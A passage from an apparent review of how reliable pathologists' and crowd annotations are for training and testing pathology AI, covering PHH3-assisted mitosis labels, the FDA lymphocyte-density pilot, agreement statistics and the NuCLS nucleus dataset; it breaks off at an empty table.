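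Ganz and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Once a pathologist knows that a nucleus has stained brown, a vague shape in H&E looks more like a dividing nucleus. All 13 pathologists had the same extra information, which pushed them towards the same judgement. Agreement therefore rose partly because they made the same error about what the H&E image shows.

The labels may still be biologically correct, since most cells that take up PHH3 are dividing. But a detector that receives only H&E images can't learn to find cells that look no different from their neighbours, and training it on these labels may make it mark similar nuclei that are not dividing. Doctors also interpret the count using thresholds based on H&E, so adding cells visible only with PHH3 would make some tumours seem more aggressive than they should under the grading scheme.

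The marker also corrected omissions. The remaining 136 new cells were recognisable in H&E, which means many pathologists had probably overlooked them the first time. The split between 172 and 136 is uncertain, however, because Fleiss's kappa among the three judges was only 0.20.

PHH3 stains cells in early prophase, before their nuclei look distinctive, so one would expect many of the new cells to be in early phases. An experienced pathologist placed 48% of the 308 in prophase or prometaphase. This is weak evidence by itself, because early phases are also common among ordinary H&E labels. In *A Subphase-Labeled Mitotic Dataset for AI-powered Cell Division Analysis* (Ivan, Hirling and colleagues, 2026), a trained expert sorted the figures in a large H&E dataset and placed 51% of the normal ones in those two phases. The tumours differed between the two sets, and combining the two phases could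 hide an excess of early prophase. The judgements made from H&E alone are better evidence that the marker added cells that are unrecognisable on H&E.

### Detectors trained on each set of labels

Ganz and colleagues then trained detection models on tissue with both kinds of labels. The tissue came from 84 regions in the test set of the 2022 Mitosis Domain Generalization (MIDOG) challenge, one of a series of competitions for such models. They repeated the training on five random splits and tested each model on held-out MIDOG regions and on the 20 regions that the 13 pathologists had labelled.

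The table gives average precision, which summarises a detector's precision as it finds a larger share of the mitotic figures. A perfect detector scores 1. In each heading, the first label type was used for training and the second for testing.

| Detector and test regions | H&E, H&E | H&E, PHH3 | PHH3, H&E | PHH3, PHH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small H&E detector, MIDOG | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
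| Large H&E detector, MIDOG | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Dual-stain detector, MIDOG | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small H&E detector, 20 regions | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Large H&E detector, 20 regions | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Dual-stain detector, 20 regions | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Better agreement among annotators did not produce better H&E detectors. Detectors trained on H&E labels scored 0.06 lower when tested against PHH3-assisted labels. Training on PHH3-assisted labels brought no clear benefit. The small detector gained 0.03 to 0.04 on PHH3-assisted test labels, but its scores varied by similar amounts between training runs.

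In the training comparison, the number of annotators changed along with the stain, because three pathologists made the H&E labels for the MIDOG regions and a single expert made the PHH3-assisted ones. The labels for the 20 test regions don't have this problem, because the same 13 people made both sets.

The dual-stain detector received both images, as the annotators had. Its average precision rose to 0.79 and 0.81 when the labels for training and testing were both PHH3-assisted. This suggests that the PHH3-assisted labels were not simply careless, because the second image should not have helped if they were. Size does not explain the gain, since the large H&E detector had more adjustable parameters than the dual-stain one. On H&E test labels, the two detectors performed almost equally.

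This shows that the new labels depend on information in the PHH3 image. It doesn't prove that H&E lacks that information, because a detector with more training data might learn faint signs that these missed. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that a model's failure to use a signal is only indirect evidence that the signal is absent.

They also removed the 172 unrecognisable cells from the test labels. The H&E detectors then achieved their best results, as expected when a test no longer includes cells they can't find. The dual-stain detector trained on PHH3-assisted labels did worse, evidently because it had been finding many of those cells with the help of the marker, and these detections now counted as mistakes. This decline, together with the three pathologists' judgements, supports the explanation that the two images contain different information.

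Ganz and colleagues recommend using PHH3 to find candidates, then asking a panel to judge the doubtful ones, mixed with imposters, from H&E alone. The marker would reduce omissions, and the panel would remove cells that an H&E detector cannot recognise.

### Errors in the marker

A marker stain is a useful check on a pathologist's labels because its errors have different causes. The PHH3 stain is less reliable late in cell division. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), the report on MIDOG 2022, shows a cell in telophase that looks characteristic in H&E but is inconclusive in PHH3. Handling also damaged the tissue of two cases so badly that it could not be restained.

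The stain may also weaken as tissue blocks age. In *The value of phosphohistone H3 as a proliferation marker*, counting with PHH3 raised the mitotic grade of 29 breast cancers and lowered that of 17. Most of the 17 came from older blocks, which suggests that the protein had deteriorated. A project that treated every unstained cell in such a block as not dividing would replace pathologists' errors with a laboratory error that affects the whole slide.

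Some laboratories apply both stains to one slide at the same time. *Improving mitotic cell counting accuracy and efficiency using phosphohistone‐H3 (PHH3) antibody* reports that this raised the ICC for counts from 0.51 to 0.82 and halved the counting time. The median count also rose from 16 to 20, so pathologists would need new thresholds to use these counts for grading.

### How large datasets look for missed figures

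Early datasets relied on people to find every figure. *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014) describes a challenge for which two pathologists independently searched the same regions. Figures that both marked went into the reference, and two other pathologists judged those that only one had marked. The second pair did not search the slides, so any figure that the first pair had both missed was labeled as background.

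Later projects added an algorithm to the search. Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale dataset for mitotic figure assessment on whole slide images*, used a neural network to propose missed cells in 32 slides of canine tumours, and two experts then assessed them. For MIDOG++, a collection of 503 regions from seven tumour types, Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, describe the following procedure:

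1. One pathologist screens every region twice and marks both mitotic figures and imposters.
2. A network trained on these marks searches regions it has not been trained on. A low detection threshold makes it propose many candidates.
3. A second pathologist classifies a small image of every candidate without knowing the first label.
4. A third pathologist decides the cases on which the first two disagree.

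The many false proposals help keep annotators from assuming that the network is right. But the network learned from the first pathologist, so it may miss the same unusual figures that the pathologist tends to miss. The small images also leave out surrounding tissue that might show, for example, that a dark nucleus lies in a damaged area.

The first two pathologists disagreed on 20% of the MIDOG++ candidates, which implies a kappa of about 0.60. The third pathologist called slightly more than half of the disputed cells mitotic, so about 23% of the final mitotic figures were decided by a vote of two to one.

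The MIDOG 2025 challenge adopted much of Ganz and colleagues' proposal. Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, explain that one pathologist searched with PHH3, a second judged the candidates and imposters from H&E alone, and a third settled disagreements. The challenge used this procedure for all the new regions but kept the older H&E-only labels for 100 of the test set's 365 regions.

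Kappa between the first two pathologists was 0.48, lower than the figure implied for MIDOG++, but this doesn't mean the labels are worse. Only one of the two had the marker, so some disagreements should be over the cells that the procedure aims to remove. The new regions also included areas chosen because they had many imposters.

The same three pathologists labelled MIDOG++, labelled the MIDOG 2025 test set, and judged the 308 cells in Ganz and colleagues' study. If they share a labelling habit, both the training and the test labels will reflect it, and a detector that copies it will score well. The best detector in the 2025 challenge had an F1 of 0.740, whereas the 13 pathologists averaged 0.53 with H&E alone. This comparison does not show that the detector recognises mitotic figures better than pathologists do, because the tissue and the reference differed and the detector's training data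 included MIDOG++.

### Normal and atypical figures

Some recent datasets divide mitotic figures into normal and atypical ones. In an atypical figure, the chromosomes separate wrongly or the division is otherwise abnormal, and a high proportion of such figures may indicate a worse prognosis. Annotators classify a fixed list of cells, so kappa is a suitable measure of their agreement. Two pathologists working independently reached a kappa of 0.68 on the MIDOG 2025 test set.

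In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis*, Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2025) report that three experts agreed unanimously on 78.2% of 3,720 mitotic figures from human breast cancer, and five experts on 69.6% of 2,107 from six other tumour types. These percentages are hard to compare because unanimity becomes less likely with more annotators, and neither accounts for chance agreement. The published counts imply a Fleiss's kappa between 0.43 and 0.65 for the three experts, and between 0.22 and 0.56 for the five. Narrower estimates would require the individual votes.

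A single annotator labelled the 746 figures in Banerjee and colleagues' third dataset. Ivan and colleagues' relabelled version of MIDOG++ also had a single annotator, who called 17.6% of the figures atypical. Banerjee and colleagues drew a set of 2,107 figures from MIDOG++, leaving out breast cancer, and their five experts called only 10.4% of these atypical by majority vote.

The breast cancers are unlikely to explain this gap. If only 10.4% of the other figures were atypical, about 60% of the breast cancer figures would have to be atypical to produce it. Banerjee and colleagues' three experts found 22.4% in breast cancer. The mix of tumours may account for some of the difference, but the single expert probably also had a lower threshold for calling a figure atypical. Majority voting could widen the gap, because it discards an "atypical" label chosen by only one or two of the five experts.

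## Lymphocyte density estimated by 29 pathologists on a microscope and two web platforms

Some labels are percentages that pathologists estimate by eye, such as how densely lymphocytes fill the tissue around a tumour. They usually work from an H&E slide and have no inexpensive stain to check the estimate against, because methods that mark the cells chemically take more time, money and tissue. In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks three receptors that laboratories routinely test for, patients whose tumours contain many lymphocytes tend to live longer and respond better to treatment.

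The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leads the High-Throughput Truthing project, which is building a set of pathologists' lymphocyte density estimates for testing AI models. *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* (Elfer, Dudgeon and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's pilot, which ran from February 2020 to May 2021.

### A pilot with volunteers

The 64 slides came from breast cancer biopsies, one per patient. A pathologist picked ten square ROIs on each slide, half a millimetre on a side, and the organisers divided the 640 ROIs into eight batches of 80. Annotators first decided whether an ROI was evaluable, meaning that it contained tumour-associated stroma, the connective tissue that reacts to an invading cancer. If it did, they estimated

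density = area of lymphocytes in the stroma / area of tumour-associated stroma × 100%

Pathologists could work on a microscope that moved automatically to each ROI, or on either of two web platforms.

| Platform | Pathologists | Annotations | Average time per ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope (eeDAP) | 7 | 440 | 74 seconds |
| PathPresenter | 10 | 1,833 | 30 seconds |
| caMicroscope | 20 | 5,100 | 39 seconds |

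Eight of the 29 volunteers used more than one platform. The microscope was slower because it had to move between regions of interest and match each slide to its scan. The pandemic also ended the in-person sessions.

Elfer and colleagues count 7,373 density estimates from the pilot, but in 1,415 of them the pathologist called the ROI not evaluable and gave no density. Of the remaining 5,958, three quarters were 10% or lower and 5% were above 40%. The dataset the FDA released on 1 May 2026 has 7,898 estimates for the same 640 ROIs. The FDA offers it for developing statistical methods that compare AI models with several experts, and warns that the annotations vary widely.

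The organisers wanted at least five pathologists for every ROI and asked volunteers to take the batches in random order, but didn't enforce the order. Batch 1 received 16 sets of annotations and every other batch between seven and nine, so an average over all annotations gives batch 1 about twice the weight of any other batch. Volunteers who gave up early probably did batch 1 and little else, so differences between batches may also reflect how committed the volunteers were.

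About 90 minutes of training was available, but nobody recorded who completed it, so the pilot can't show whether training improved agreement. Information on experience is also incomplete. Elfer and colleagues list 19 board-certified pathologists (3 to 44 years since certification), four residents and six people who gave no details. A later account of the same pilot, in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024), lists 13 pathologists, four residents and ten people marked unknown, 27 in total.

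### Disagreement over which regions to score

Two pathologists annotated all 640 ROIs on PathPresenter. One called 92 of them not evaluable, and the other called 189 not evaluable.

| | Pathologist 1 gave a density | Pathologist 1: not evaluable |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 2 gave a density | 448 | 3 |
| Pathologist 2: not evaluable | 100 | 89 |

They agreed on whether to score an ROI in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Because they scored ROIs at such different rates, the highest possible kappa was 0.57, so almost all of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness, like the one between pathologists B and F on the cervical slides. Pathologist 2 required clearer evidence of tumour-associated stroma before giving a number.

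Any statistic for agreement on density can use only the 448 ROIs that both pathologists scored, so it leaves out the 100 on which they disagreed about whether a density existed. The published counts imply that pathologist 1 scored at least 74 of those 100 at 10% or lower. If an AI model reported 5% for one of the ROIs that pathologist 1 scored this low, pathologist 1 would agree, but the other pathologist would say the model had measured the wrong tissue.

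### Differences that grow with density

Elfer and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square difference for the 448 ROIs. They squared the difference between the two estimates for each ROI, averaged the squares and took the square root. The result is in percentage points and gives large differences more weight than a simple average would.

| Average of the two estimates | ROIs | Root-mean-square difference |
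|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 319 | 4.62 |
| 11–40% | 93 | 14.25 |
| 41–100% | 36 | 26.25 |
| All | 448 | 10.62 |

The paper's abstract gives 4.46 for the lowest band, but the table's 4.62 is probably correct. Combining 4.62 with the figures for the other two bands gives the overall figure of 10.62, whereas 4.46 would give 10.57.

The overall difference depends heavily on the mix of ROIs. The top band contains 8% of them but contributes about half of the total squared difference. If each band had the same number of ROIs, the overall difference between the same two pathologists would be 17.4 points. The two pathologists placed 67 of the 448 ROIs (15%) in different bands. Clinical experts had proposed these bands as possible categories for managing patients.

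A Bland–Altman plot shows whether one person always scores higher than another, which a root-mean-square difference doesn't reveal. Each item is a point, with the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. A line marks the mean difference, and two more lines, the limits of agreement, lie about two standard deviations above and below it. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should fall between the limits.

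The High-Throughput Truthing project's *HTT Test Report*, a sample of the feedback that candidates for the project's main study receive, lists six experts' scores on 36 ROIs. For example, Experts 2 and 4 both gave a density for 25 of these ROIs, and Expert 2's densities were 3.96 points higher on average. The standard deviation of the differences is 9.98, so the limits of agreement are 3.96 ± 19.96, or −16 to +24 points.

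These limits fit poorly at both ends of the scale. On the 11 ROIs that both experts scored at 10% or lower, Expert 2 scored 0 to 8 points higher than Expert 4. On ROI 32, Expert 2 scored 35 points higher (60% versus 25%). Elfer and colleagues therefore plotted each band separately, although they considered the data in the upper two bands too sparse for confidence intervals.

The way the density is calculated may explain part of this pattern. Suppose lymphocytes cover 20% of an ROI. An annotator who thinks stroma covers half the ROI will report a density of 40%, and one who thinks it covers a quarter will report 80%. If lymphocytes cover only 2% of the ROI, the same disagreement about the stroma produces estimates of 4% and 8%.

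Annotators can also share this kind of error. Garcia, Ly and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Material for the Assessment of Stromal Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes*, warn that crowded lymphocytes can hide the stroma beneath them. Annotators who leave out the hidden stroma will overestimate the density, and they will tend to do so on the same ROIs. Crushed tumour cells, which look like lymphocytes, could also lead many annotators to overestimate it.

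If a project stores only the final density, it's impossible to find the step at which two annotators disagreed. In *An interpretable framework for inter-observer agreement measurements in TILs scoring*, Capar, Ekinci and colleagues (2024) had four pathologists outline the stroma and mark the lymphocytes in 25 images, so that agreement could be measured separately for the outlines, the cells and the resulting scores. Annotators differ mostly along borders, so the team also devised a version of Fleiss's kappa that gives less weight to pixels near an outline. On the same drawings, it was up to 32% higher than the ordinary version.

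### Why standard methods did not fit

Many standard methods for numerical scores assume that the random error is about equally large for every item. Elfer and colleagues found instead that the variance among pathologists rises with the mean. Taking logarithms often solves this problem, but it works best when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. Here the standard deviation was very large relative to the mean at low densities and relatively smaller at high ones. Neither logarithms nor the other transformations they tried equalized the variance, so they planned to try methods based on ranks or on the three bands.

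The second assumption fails because each slide supplies ten ROIs, which share a patient, a stain and a scan. A feature that misleads a pathologist in one ROI may do so in the other nine. If errors on ROIs from the same slide had a correlation of 0.3, for example, 640 ROIs would estimate the average error only as precisely as 173 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that its pilot analysis ignored this correlation. A bootstrap should resample whole slides instead of single ROIs, or its confidence interval will be too narrow.

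### How the choice of regions changes the ICC

The ICC, the usual summary for scores like these, depends strongly on which items are in the sample. The experts' scores for 12 of the 36 ROIs, of which they found the first six hard and the last six easy, show this.

| ROI | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07 | 40 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
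| 09 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 67 |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 61 |
| 20 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 59 |
| 32 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| 36 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 41 |
| 01 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 03 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 21 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| 22 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 86 |
| 23 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

The simplest version, the one-way ICC, treats every difference between experts on the same ROI as error, whether it comes from a habit of scoring high or from chance. It needs only two mean squares, one for differences between ROIs and one for differences within them. For the six hard ROIs these are 1,262.2 and 203.2, and with six experts

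ICC = (1,262.2 − 203.2) / (1,262.2 + 5 × 203.2) = 0.46

Adding the six easy ROIs changes the mean squares to 7,232.6 and 105.2 and doubles the ICC to 0.92, even though the experts' scores on the hard ROIs stay the same.

The easy ROIs raise the ICC in two ways. They lower the average error variance from 203 to 105, because the experts barely differ on them. They also widen the range of densities, which raises the estimated variance due to real differences between ROIs from 176 to 1,188. The smaller error alone would have raised the ICC to 0.63, and the wider range alone to 0.85.

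A narrow range of densities can make very good agreement look poor. The ICC for ROIs 01, 03 and 12 is 0.30, even though no two experts were more than seven points apart on any of them and all the experts would have put each patient in the lowest band.

All six experts gave a density for 24 of the 36 ROIs, and the ICC for those is 0.95. It excludes every ROI that any expert called not evaluable. One of these was ROI 25, which two experts scored at 90% and one at 0%, while the other three called it not evaluable.

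Even the 0.46 may be too favourable, because the experts recorded most of these scores after discussing the ROIs as a group (Garcia, Elfer and colleagues, 2022, *Development of Training Materials for Pathologists to Provide Machine Learning Validation Data*).

The project's main study, which began in June 2023, deliberately includes more ROIs of medium and high density. This is sensible because the pilot had few of them, but it will tend to raise the ICC even if the pathologists are no better. Comparing the two studies fairly would require the differences in percentage points within each density band.

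### A test for annotators

Because the pilot's estimates varied so much, the organisers decided to test pathologists before admitting them to the main study. They chose 72 ROIs from the pilot, two thirds from those where the volunteers' estimates had varied most and one third from those where they had varied least. Seven pathologists and a scientist then discussed the ROIs in eight online sessions. Six of these experts scored every ROI, and the organisers used their scores to build two tests of 36 ROIs each.

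Garcia and colleagues report that the experts varied much less than the volunteers on the same ROIs, with a median variance of 14 compared with 212. Expertise is only one possible reason. The experts had discussed many of the ROIs first. The organisers had also picked most of the 72 ROIs because the volunteers' scores happened to be far apart, so a second group of volunteers would probably have varied less too. Garcia and colleagues call the comparison observational.

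The first test is for practice. After saving each answer, the candidate sees the experts' scores and comments while the ROI is still on the screen. The second is the proficiency test, for which the experts had scored all the ROIs before discussing them. According to the High-Throughput Truthing project's *training 2023* page, pathologists must complete a course and pass this test to take part in the main study. The scoring works as follows:

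1. Take the ROIs that one expert scored at or below 10%, and calculate the share that the candidate also scored at or below 10%.
2. Do the same for the ROIs that the expert scored above 10%, and then repeat both steps with a threshold of 40%. This gives four rates.
3. Repeat the calculation with each of the other five experts as the reference.
4. Calculate the same four rates for every pair of experts. The lowest value of each rate is its pass mark.
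5. Pass the candidate who reaches all four pass marks with all six experts.

Under this rule, candidates don't have to agree with the experts more closely than the experts agree with each other. Candidates are also compared with real people, which avoids the artificial compromises that merging scores can produce. But the standard depends on the two experts who differ most. In the practice test, the pass mark for densities above 40% was 0.545, because Expert 6 scored 11 ROIs above 40% and Expert 1 scored only six of those above 40%. Expert 1 scored two of the other five at exactly 40%, so scoring each of them one percentage point higher would have raised the two experts' agreement from six ROIs to eight.

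A larger panel would have more pairs, so the lowest rate among them could only stay the same or fall. But candidates would also face more comparisons and could fail because of one unusual expert. This seems to have happened in a sample result for the proficiency test, the High-Throughput Truthing project's *HTT Test Report* (2023). The candidate met 23 of the 24 requirements but failed the comparison with Expert 1 on densities at or below 40%, with a rate of 0.581 when the pass mark was 0.613. These rates correspond to 18 and 19 of 31 ROIs, so the candidate needed one more match to pass.

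Expert 1 called all 36 ROIs evaluable. The candidate and Experts 2, 3 and 6 called five of them not evaluable, but all five counted as errors for the candidate in the comparison with Expert 1. The candidate would have passed by giving any one of those five a low density. The candidate also scored high, by about eight points on average, which caused the other eight mismatches with Expert 1.

As the example shows, the rule doesn't reward candidates for recognising that an ROI can't be evaluated. An ROI that an expert called not evaluable doesn't count towards any of the four rates for that expert, so a candidate loses nothing by giving it a density, while calling an ROI not evaluable can only lower the candidate's score. Someone who gave every ROI a density could therefore pass, although the two pathologists who annotated every ROI on PathPresenter disagreed 103 times about whether an ROI was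 evaluable. A fifth rate, for agreement on ROIs that experts called not evaluable, would fix this, but the tests would need more such ROIs to measure it reliably.

The pass marks can also be low. For densities above 40% in the proficiency test, a candidate needs to match only 44% of an expert's choices. Raising the marks would make the annotators agree more, but it wouldn't correct the experts' errors. A candidate who has learned to overlook the same hidden stroma as the panel will score higher than one who notices it. The organisers could find such errors by adding some ROIs in which a second stain had marked the lymphocytes.

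### Reporting how annotators worked

Many of the pilot's weaknesses are known only because its organisers published them. Elfer and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of disclosure into a checklist, CLEARR-AI, for anyone who publishes annotated medical images. The checklist condenses an 11-step workflow from the PathLAKE team into seven items. The table applies the first six to the pilot and lists what the organisers changed for the main study.

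| Item | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Breast cancer of unspecified type | Triple-negative cancer only, before drug treatment |
| Data dictionary | Guidelines and a tutorial, use not tracked | Compulsory course and tests |
| Study design | Volunteers chose their batches | Organisers control access to batches |
| Annotation methods | Microscope or web, with no adjudication | Microscope first, web second |
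| Image curation | Slides from one institute, no patient details | Age, gender, race, ethnicity and cancer stage recorded |
| Annotators | Experience of ten people unknown | Complete registration required |

The seventh item is a quality review during and after the study, which led the organisers to the changes in the right-hand column. They also departed from PathLAKE's advice to include only the best images, because in practice a model will be given blurred and badly stained slides.

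A checklist like this helps outsiders look for shared causes of error. A developer who learns that all the annotators took one course, or that all the slides came from one laboratory, can seek out annotators or slides from elsewhere. Completing the checklist doesn't measure those errors, and the team behind a badly designed project could complete it honestly. Elfer and colleagues tried it only on their own project, and acknowledge that they didn't develop it through a formal consensus process. The developers of a comparable framework for endoscopy did use one, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*.

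### Reproducibility and survival in melanoma

The FDA's course has also been used outside the project. In *Pathologist-Read vs AI-Driven Assessment of Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Melanoma* (2025), Aung, Liu and colleagues required all participants to complete it before scoring 60 slides of melanoma, a skin cancer. In one group, 29 pathologists estimated lymphocyte density by eye. In the other, 38 pathologists and scientists outlined the tumour on each slide, and software then detected the cells and calculated five lymphocyte scores.

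The ICC was 0.60 for the pathologists' density estimates and between 0.91 and 0.94 for the software's scores. The abstract gives 0.61 and mistakenly attributes it to the software. The pathologists also sorted the slides into the traditional categories of sparse, nonbrisk and brisk. Aung and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.44 for these categories. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly people rank the slides, so it can't be compared directly with an ICC.

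High agreement in the software group was almost guaranteed, because everyone ran the same program on the same images and only the outlines could differ. If the program missed a lymphocyte, it missed it for every operator who included that part of the slide. In a check on five images against one pathologist's annotations, the program found 60% of the immune cells. Missing the other 40% would not lower the ICC if the same cells were missed for every operator. The result still shows that people without a pathologist's training can operate the software consistently, since the 27 operators who were not board-certified pathologists had ICCs similar to those of the 11 who were.

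Evidence that the scores are useful has to come from patients' outcomes. Aung and colleagues followed 111 people with melanoma and compared those with high scores to those with low scores. A hazard ratio of 0.45 means patients with high scores died of melanoma at 45% of the rate of those with low scores, and a 95% interval that includes 1 means there may be no difference.

| Score | ICC | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
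|---|---|---|
| Software, eTILs | 0.94 | 0.45 (0.26–0.80) |
| Software, etTILs | 0.92 | 0.47 (0.27–0.83) |
| Software, esTILs | 0.91 | 0.88 (0.51–1.53) |
| Software, eaTILs | 0.92 | 0.91 (0.53–1.58) |
| Software, easTILs | 0.92 | 0.91 (0.53–1.58) |
| Pathologist's estimate, cut-off 10% | 0.60 | 0.45 (0.26–0.79) |
| Pathologist's estimate, cut-off 30% | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.31–1.22) |

In this study, a score's ICC did not indicate whether it predicted survival. All five software scores were highly reproducible, but only two were associated with survival. The easTILs score, which most resembles what pathologists estimate, showed no association despite an ICC of 0.92. The pathologist's estimate had a much lower ICC but predicted survival as well as the best software score when the cut-off was 10%.

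After adjusting for age, sex and cancer stage, Aung and colleagues found nearly identical hazard ratios for the AI-based score, eTILs (0.53, interval 0.29–0.97), and the pathologist's estimate (0.54, interval 0.29–1.01). They conclude that only the AI-based scoring was a robust and independent predictor, but that conclusion rests on a small difference between the intervals, since the first just excludes 1 and the second just includes it.

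The software's reproducibility still has some value, because a single pathologist made all the manual estimates for the survival analysis. Given the ICC of 0.60, another pathologist might have put many patients on the other side of the cut-off and obtained a different hazard ratio. Another operator of the software would probably have got much the same result.

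## Cell nuclei labelled online by medical students and pathologists

In the melanoma study, people without a pathologist's training got consistent scores because software did most of the scoring. In *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) gave a harder task to 32 medical students and medical graduates, none with residency training in pathology. They had to find and classify individual cell nuclei on breast cancer slides. Seven pathologists supervised them and labelled some of the same images. Pathologists have little time to mark thousands of nuclei, so other projects could copy the method if the non-pathologists' labels are good enough.

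"Pathologist" includes trainees here. *NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with a detailed supplement, lists three senior pathologists and four junior ones, who had completed less than two years of residency.

### One platform, two ways of collecting labels

The annotators worked from the United States, Egypt, Syria, Australia and the Maldives on a web platform called HistomicsUI. The slides came from 125 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. For each task, the annotator had to mark every nucleus in a field about 65 micrometres on a side and choose its type. The project collected 222,396 annotations.

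More than half of the nuclei come from fields that a single non-pathologist labelled. Annotators could ask pathologists about these fields on Slack, and had to post their first field for approval before continuing. Two coordinators then corrected about half of the labels, guided by a senior pathologist who looked through galleries of fields and left comments such as "change all to tumor". If an annotator had mistaken every plasma cell for a tumour cell, a coordinator could relabel them all with a script.

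For the remaining 97,300 or so annotations, several people labelled the same fields, and nobody gave feedback or corrected the results. According to the project's *multi rater* page, they worked independently. These annotations form three sets, which differ in whether the annotators saw an algorithm's suggestions.

| Set | Suggestions | Annotations | Nuclei | Suggested outlines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
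| Unbiased control | None | 37,434 | 1,569 | – |
| Bootstrap control | Rough | 19,881 | 1,349 | 148 |
| Evaluation set | Refined | 40,028 | 1,358 | 530 |

### From many boxes to one nucleus

When 20 people draw boxes on the same field, somebody has to decide which boxes belong to the same nucleus. Amgad and colleagues did this in six steps:

1. Measure how much the boxes overlap, using the Jaccard index (shared area divided by combined area).
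2. Group the boxes, starting with those that overlap most. Two groups merge only if even their worst-matched pair of boxes overlaps by at least a chosen threshold.
3. Keep each annotator's marks apart. If a group contains two boxes from one person, move one of them to a different group.
4. Let the box that overlaps best with the others stand for the whole group.
5. Give every annotator a label for every group, which is either the type they chose or "undetected" if they drew nothing there.
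6. Run the Dawid–Skene method on these labels, with "undetected" as one of the categories, to infer whether a nucleus exists and what type it is.

The third step matters where nuclei touch. If one annotator draws overlapping boxes around two neighbouring nuclei, that person evidently saw two, and the rule stops the software from merging them into one.

Amgad and colleagues ran the last step separately for pathologists and non-pathologists. They used the pathologists' result as the reference standard, and counted a nucleus as real only if at least two pathologists had marked it. The method therefore treats overlooking a nucleus as a judgement that nothing is there. If fewer than two pathologists mark a pale nucleus, it is left out of the reference, and a student who found it appears to have made a mistake.

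### What the overlap threshold changes

Two square boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways, have an overlap of 0.5 when the shift is a third of their width and 0.25 when it is 60%. For a nucleus 10 micrometres wide, two boxes can therefore be shifted by about 3 micrometres and still be linked at a threshold of 0.5, or by 6 micrometres at a threshold of 0.25. The lower threshold links carelessly drawn boxes, but it may also link boxes around neighbouring nuclei.

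With a threshold of 0.25, Amgad and colleagues obtained 1,238 nuclei, somewhat fewer than the released evaluation set contains. Krippendorff's alpha among pathologists was 0.555. Stricter thresholds gave higher agreement but fewer nuclei. The researchers kept 0.25 because moving to 0.5 would have lost nuclei for a negligible gain in agreement.

To see how this trade-off can arise, suppose two annotators mark 80 clear nuclei with closely matching boxes and agree on the type of 90% of them. They also mark 20 faint nuclei with boxes that overlap by only 0.3, and agree on the type of half. At an overlap threshold of 0.25, all 100 nuclei match and the annotators agree on 82% of them. At 0.5, only the 80 clear nuclei match, so agreement rises to 90% even though the labels haven't changed. An agreement figure for marked objects is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number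 of objects that met it.

### Finding nuclei and naming them

Annotators disagreed more about where nuclei were than about what type they were. Non-pathologists detected nuclei about as accurately as individual pathologists, with an average precision of 0.68. Junior pathologists found more of the reference nuclei than senior ones, possibly because the senior ones had less time. At least 16 non-pathologists marked 53% of lymphocytes and plasma cells, which are dark and tend to cluster, but only 21% of fibroblasts, which are paler and more scattered.

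Agreement on type rose when Amgad and colleagues merged the types into three groups: tumour cells, stromal cells, and lymphocytes with plasma cells. Alpha was then 0.66 among pathologists and 0.60 among non-pathologists. Agreement rose partly because confusion between lymphocytes and plasma cells, which was common among both pathologists and non-pathologists, no longer counted as disagreement. For each nucleus, these figures presumably leave out annotators who overlooked it. If so, like PathLAKE's kappa, they do not reflect overlooked nuclei, the larger source of disagreement.

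Amgad and colleagues measured the accuracy of the non-pathologists' merged labels against the pathologists' reference, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a given cell type, this is the probability that a randomly chosen nucleus of that type receives a higher score for it than a randomly chosen nucleus of any other type. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.93 when every nucleus counted equally, but 0.75 when every cell type counted equally.

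The second figure is lower because the non-pathologists were poor at naming uncommon cells, including macrophages and mitotic figures. For example, if three common types each had an AUROC of 0.90 and two rare types each had 0.525, the average over types would be 0.75. The 0.93 is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to count lymphocytes, but it is no use to one who needs macrophages, because it would barely change even if the macrophage labels were almost worthless.

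### How many annotators are enough

Amgad and colleagues used simulation to estimate how many annotators are needed. Starting with annotations from 18 non-pathologists, they deleted annotations at random until each field had the desired number of annotators, merged the rest and compared the result with the pathologists' reference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. Accuracy rose until there were about six non-pathologists per field and improved little after that. Stromal nuclei needed more annotators than tumour cells or lymphocytes.

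The figure of six annotators is an average over mostly common cells, and the number needed depends on how well people recognise the type of cell. The table shows the chance that a majority vote is right when annotators choose between two types and err independently.

| Annotators | Each is right 90% of the time | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
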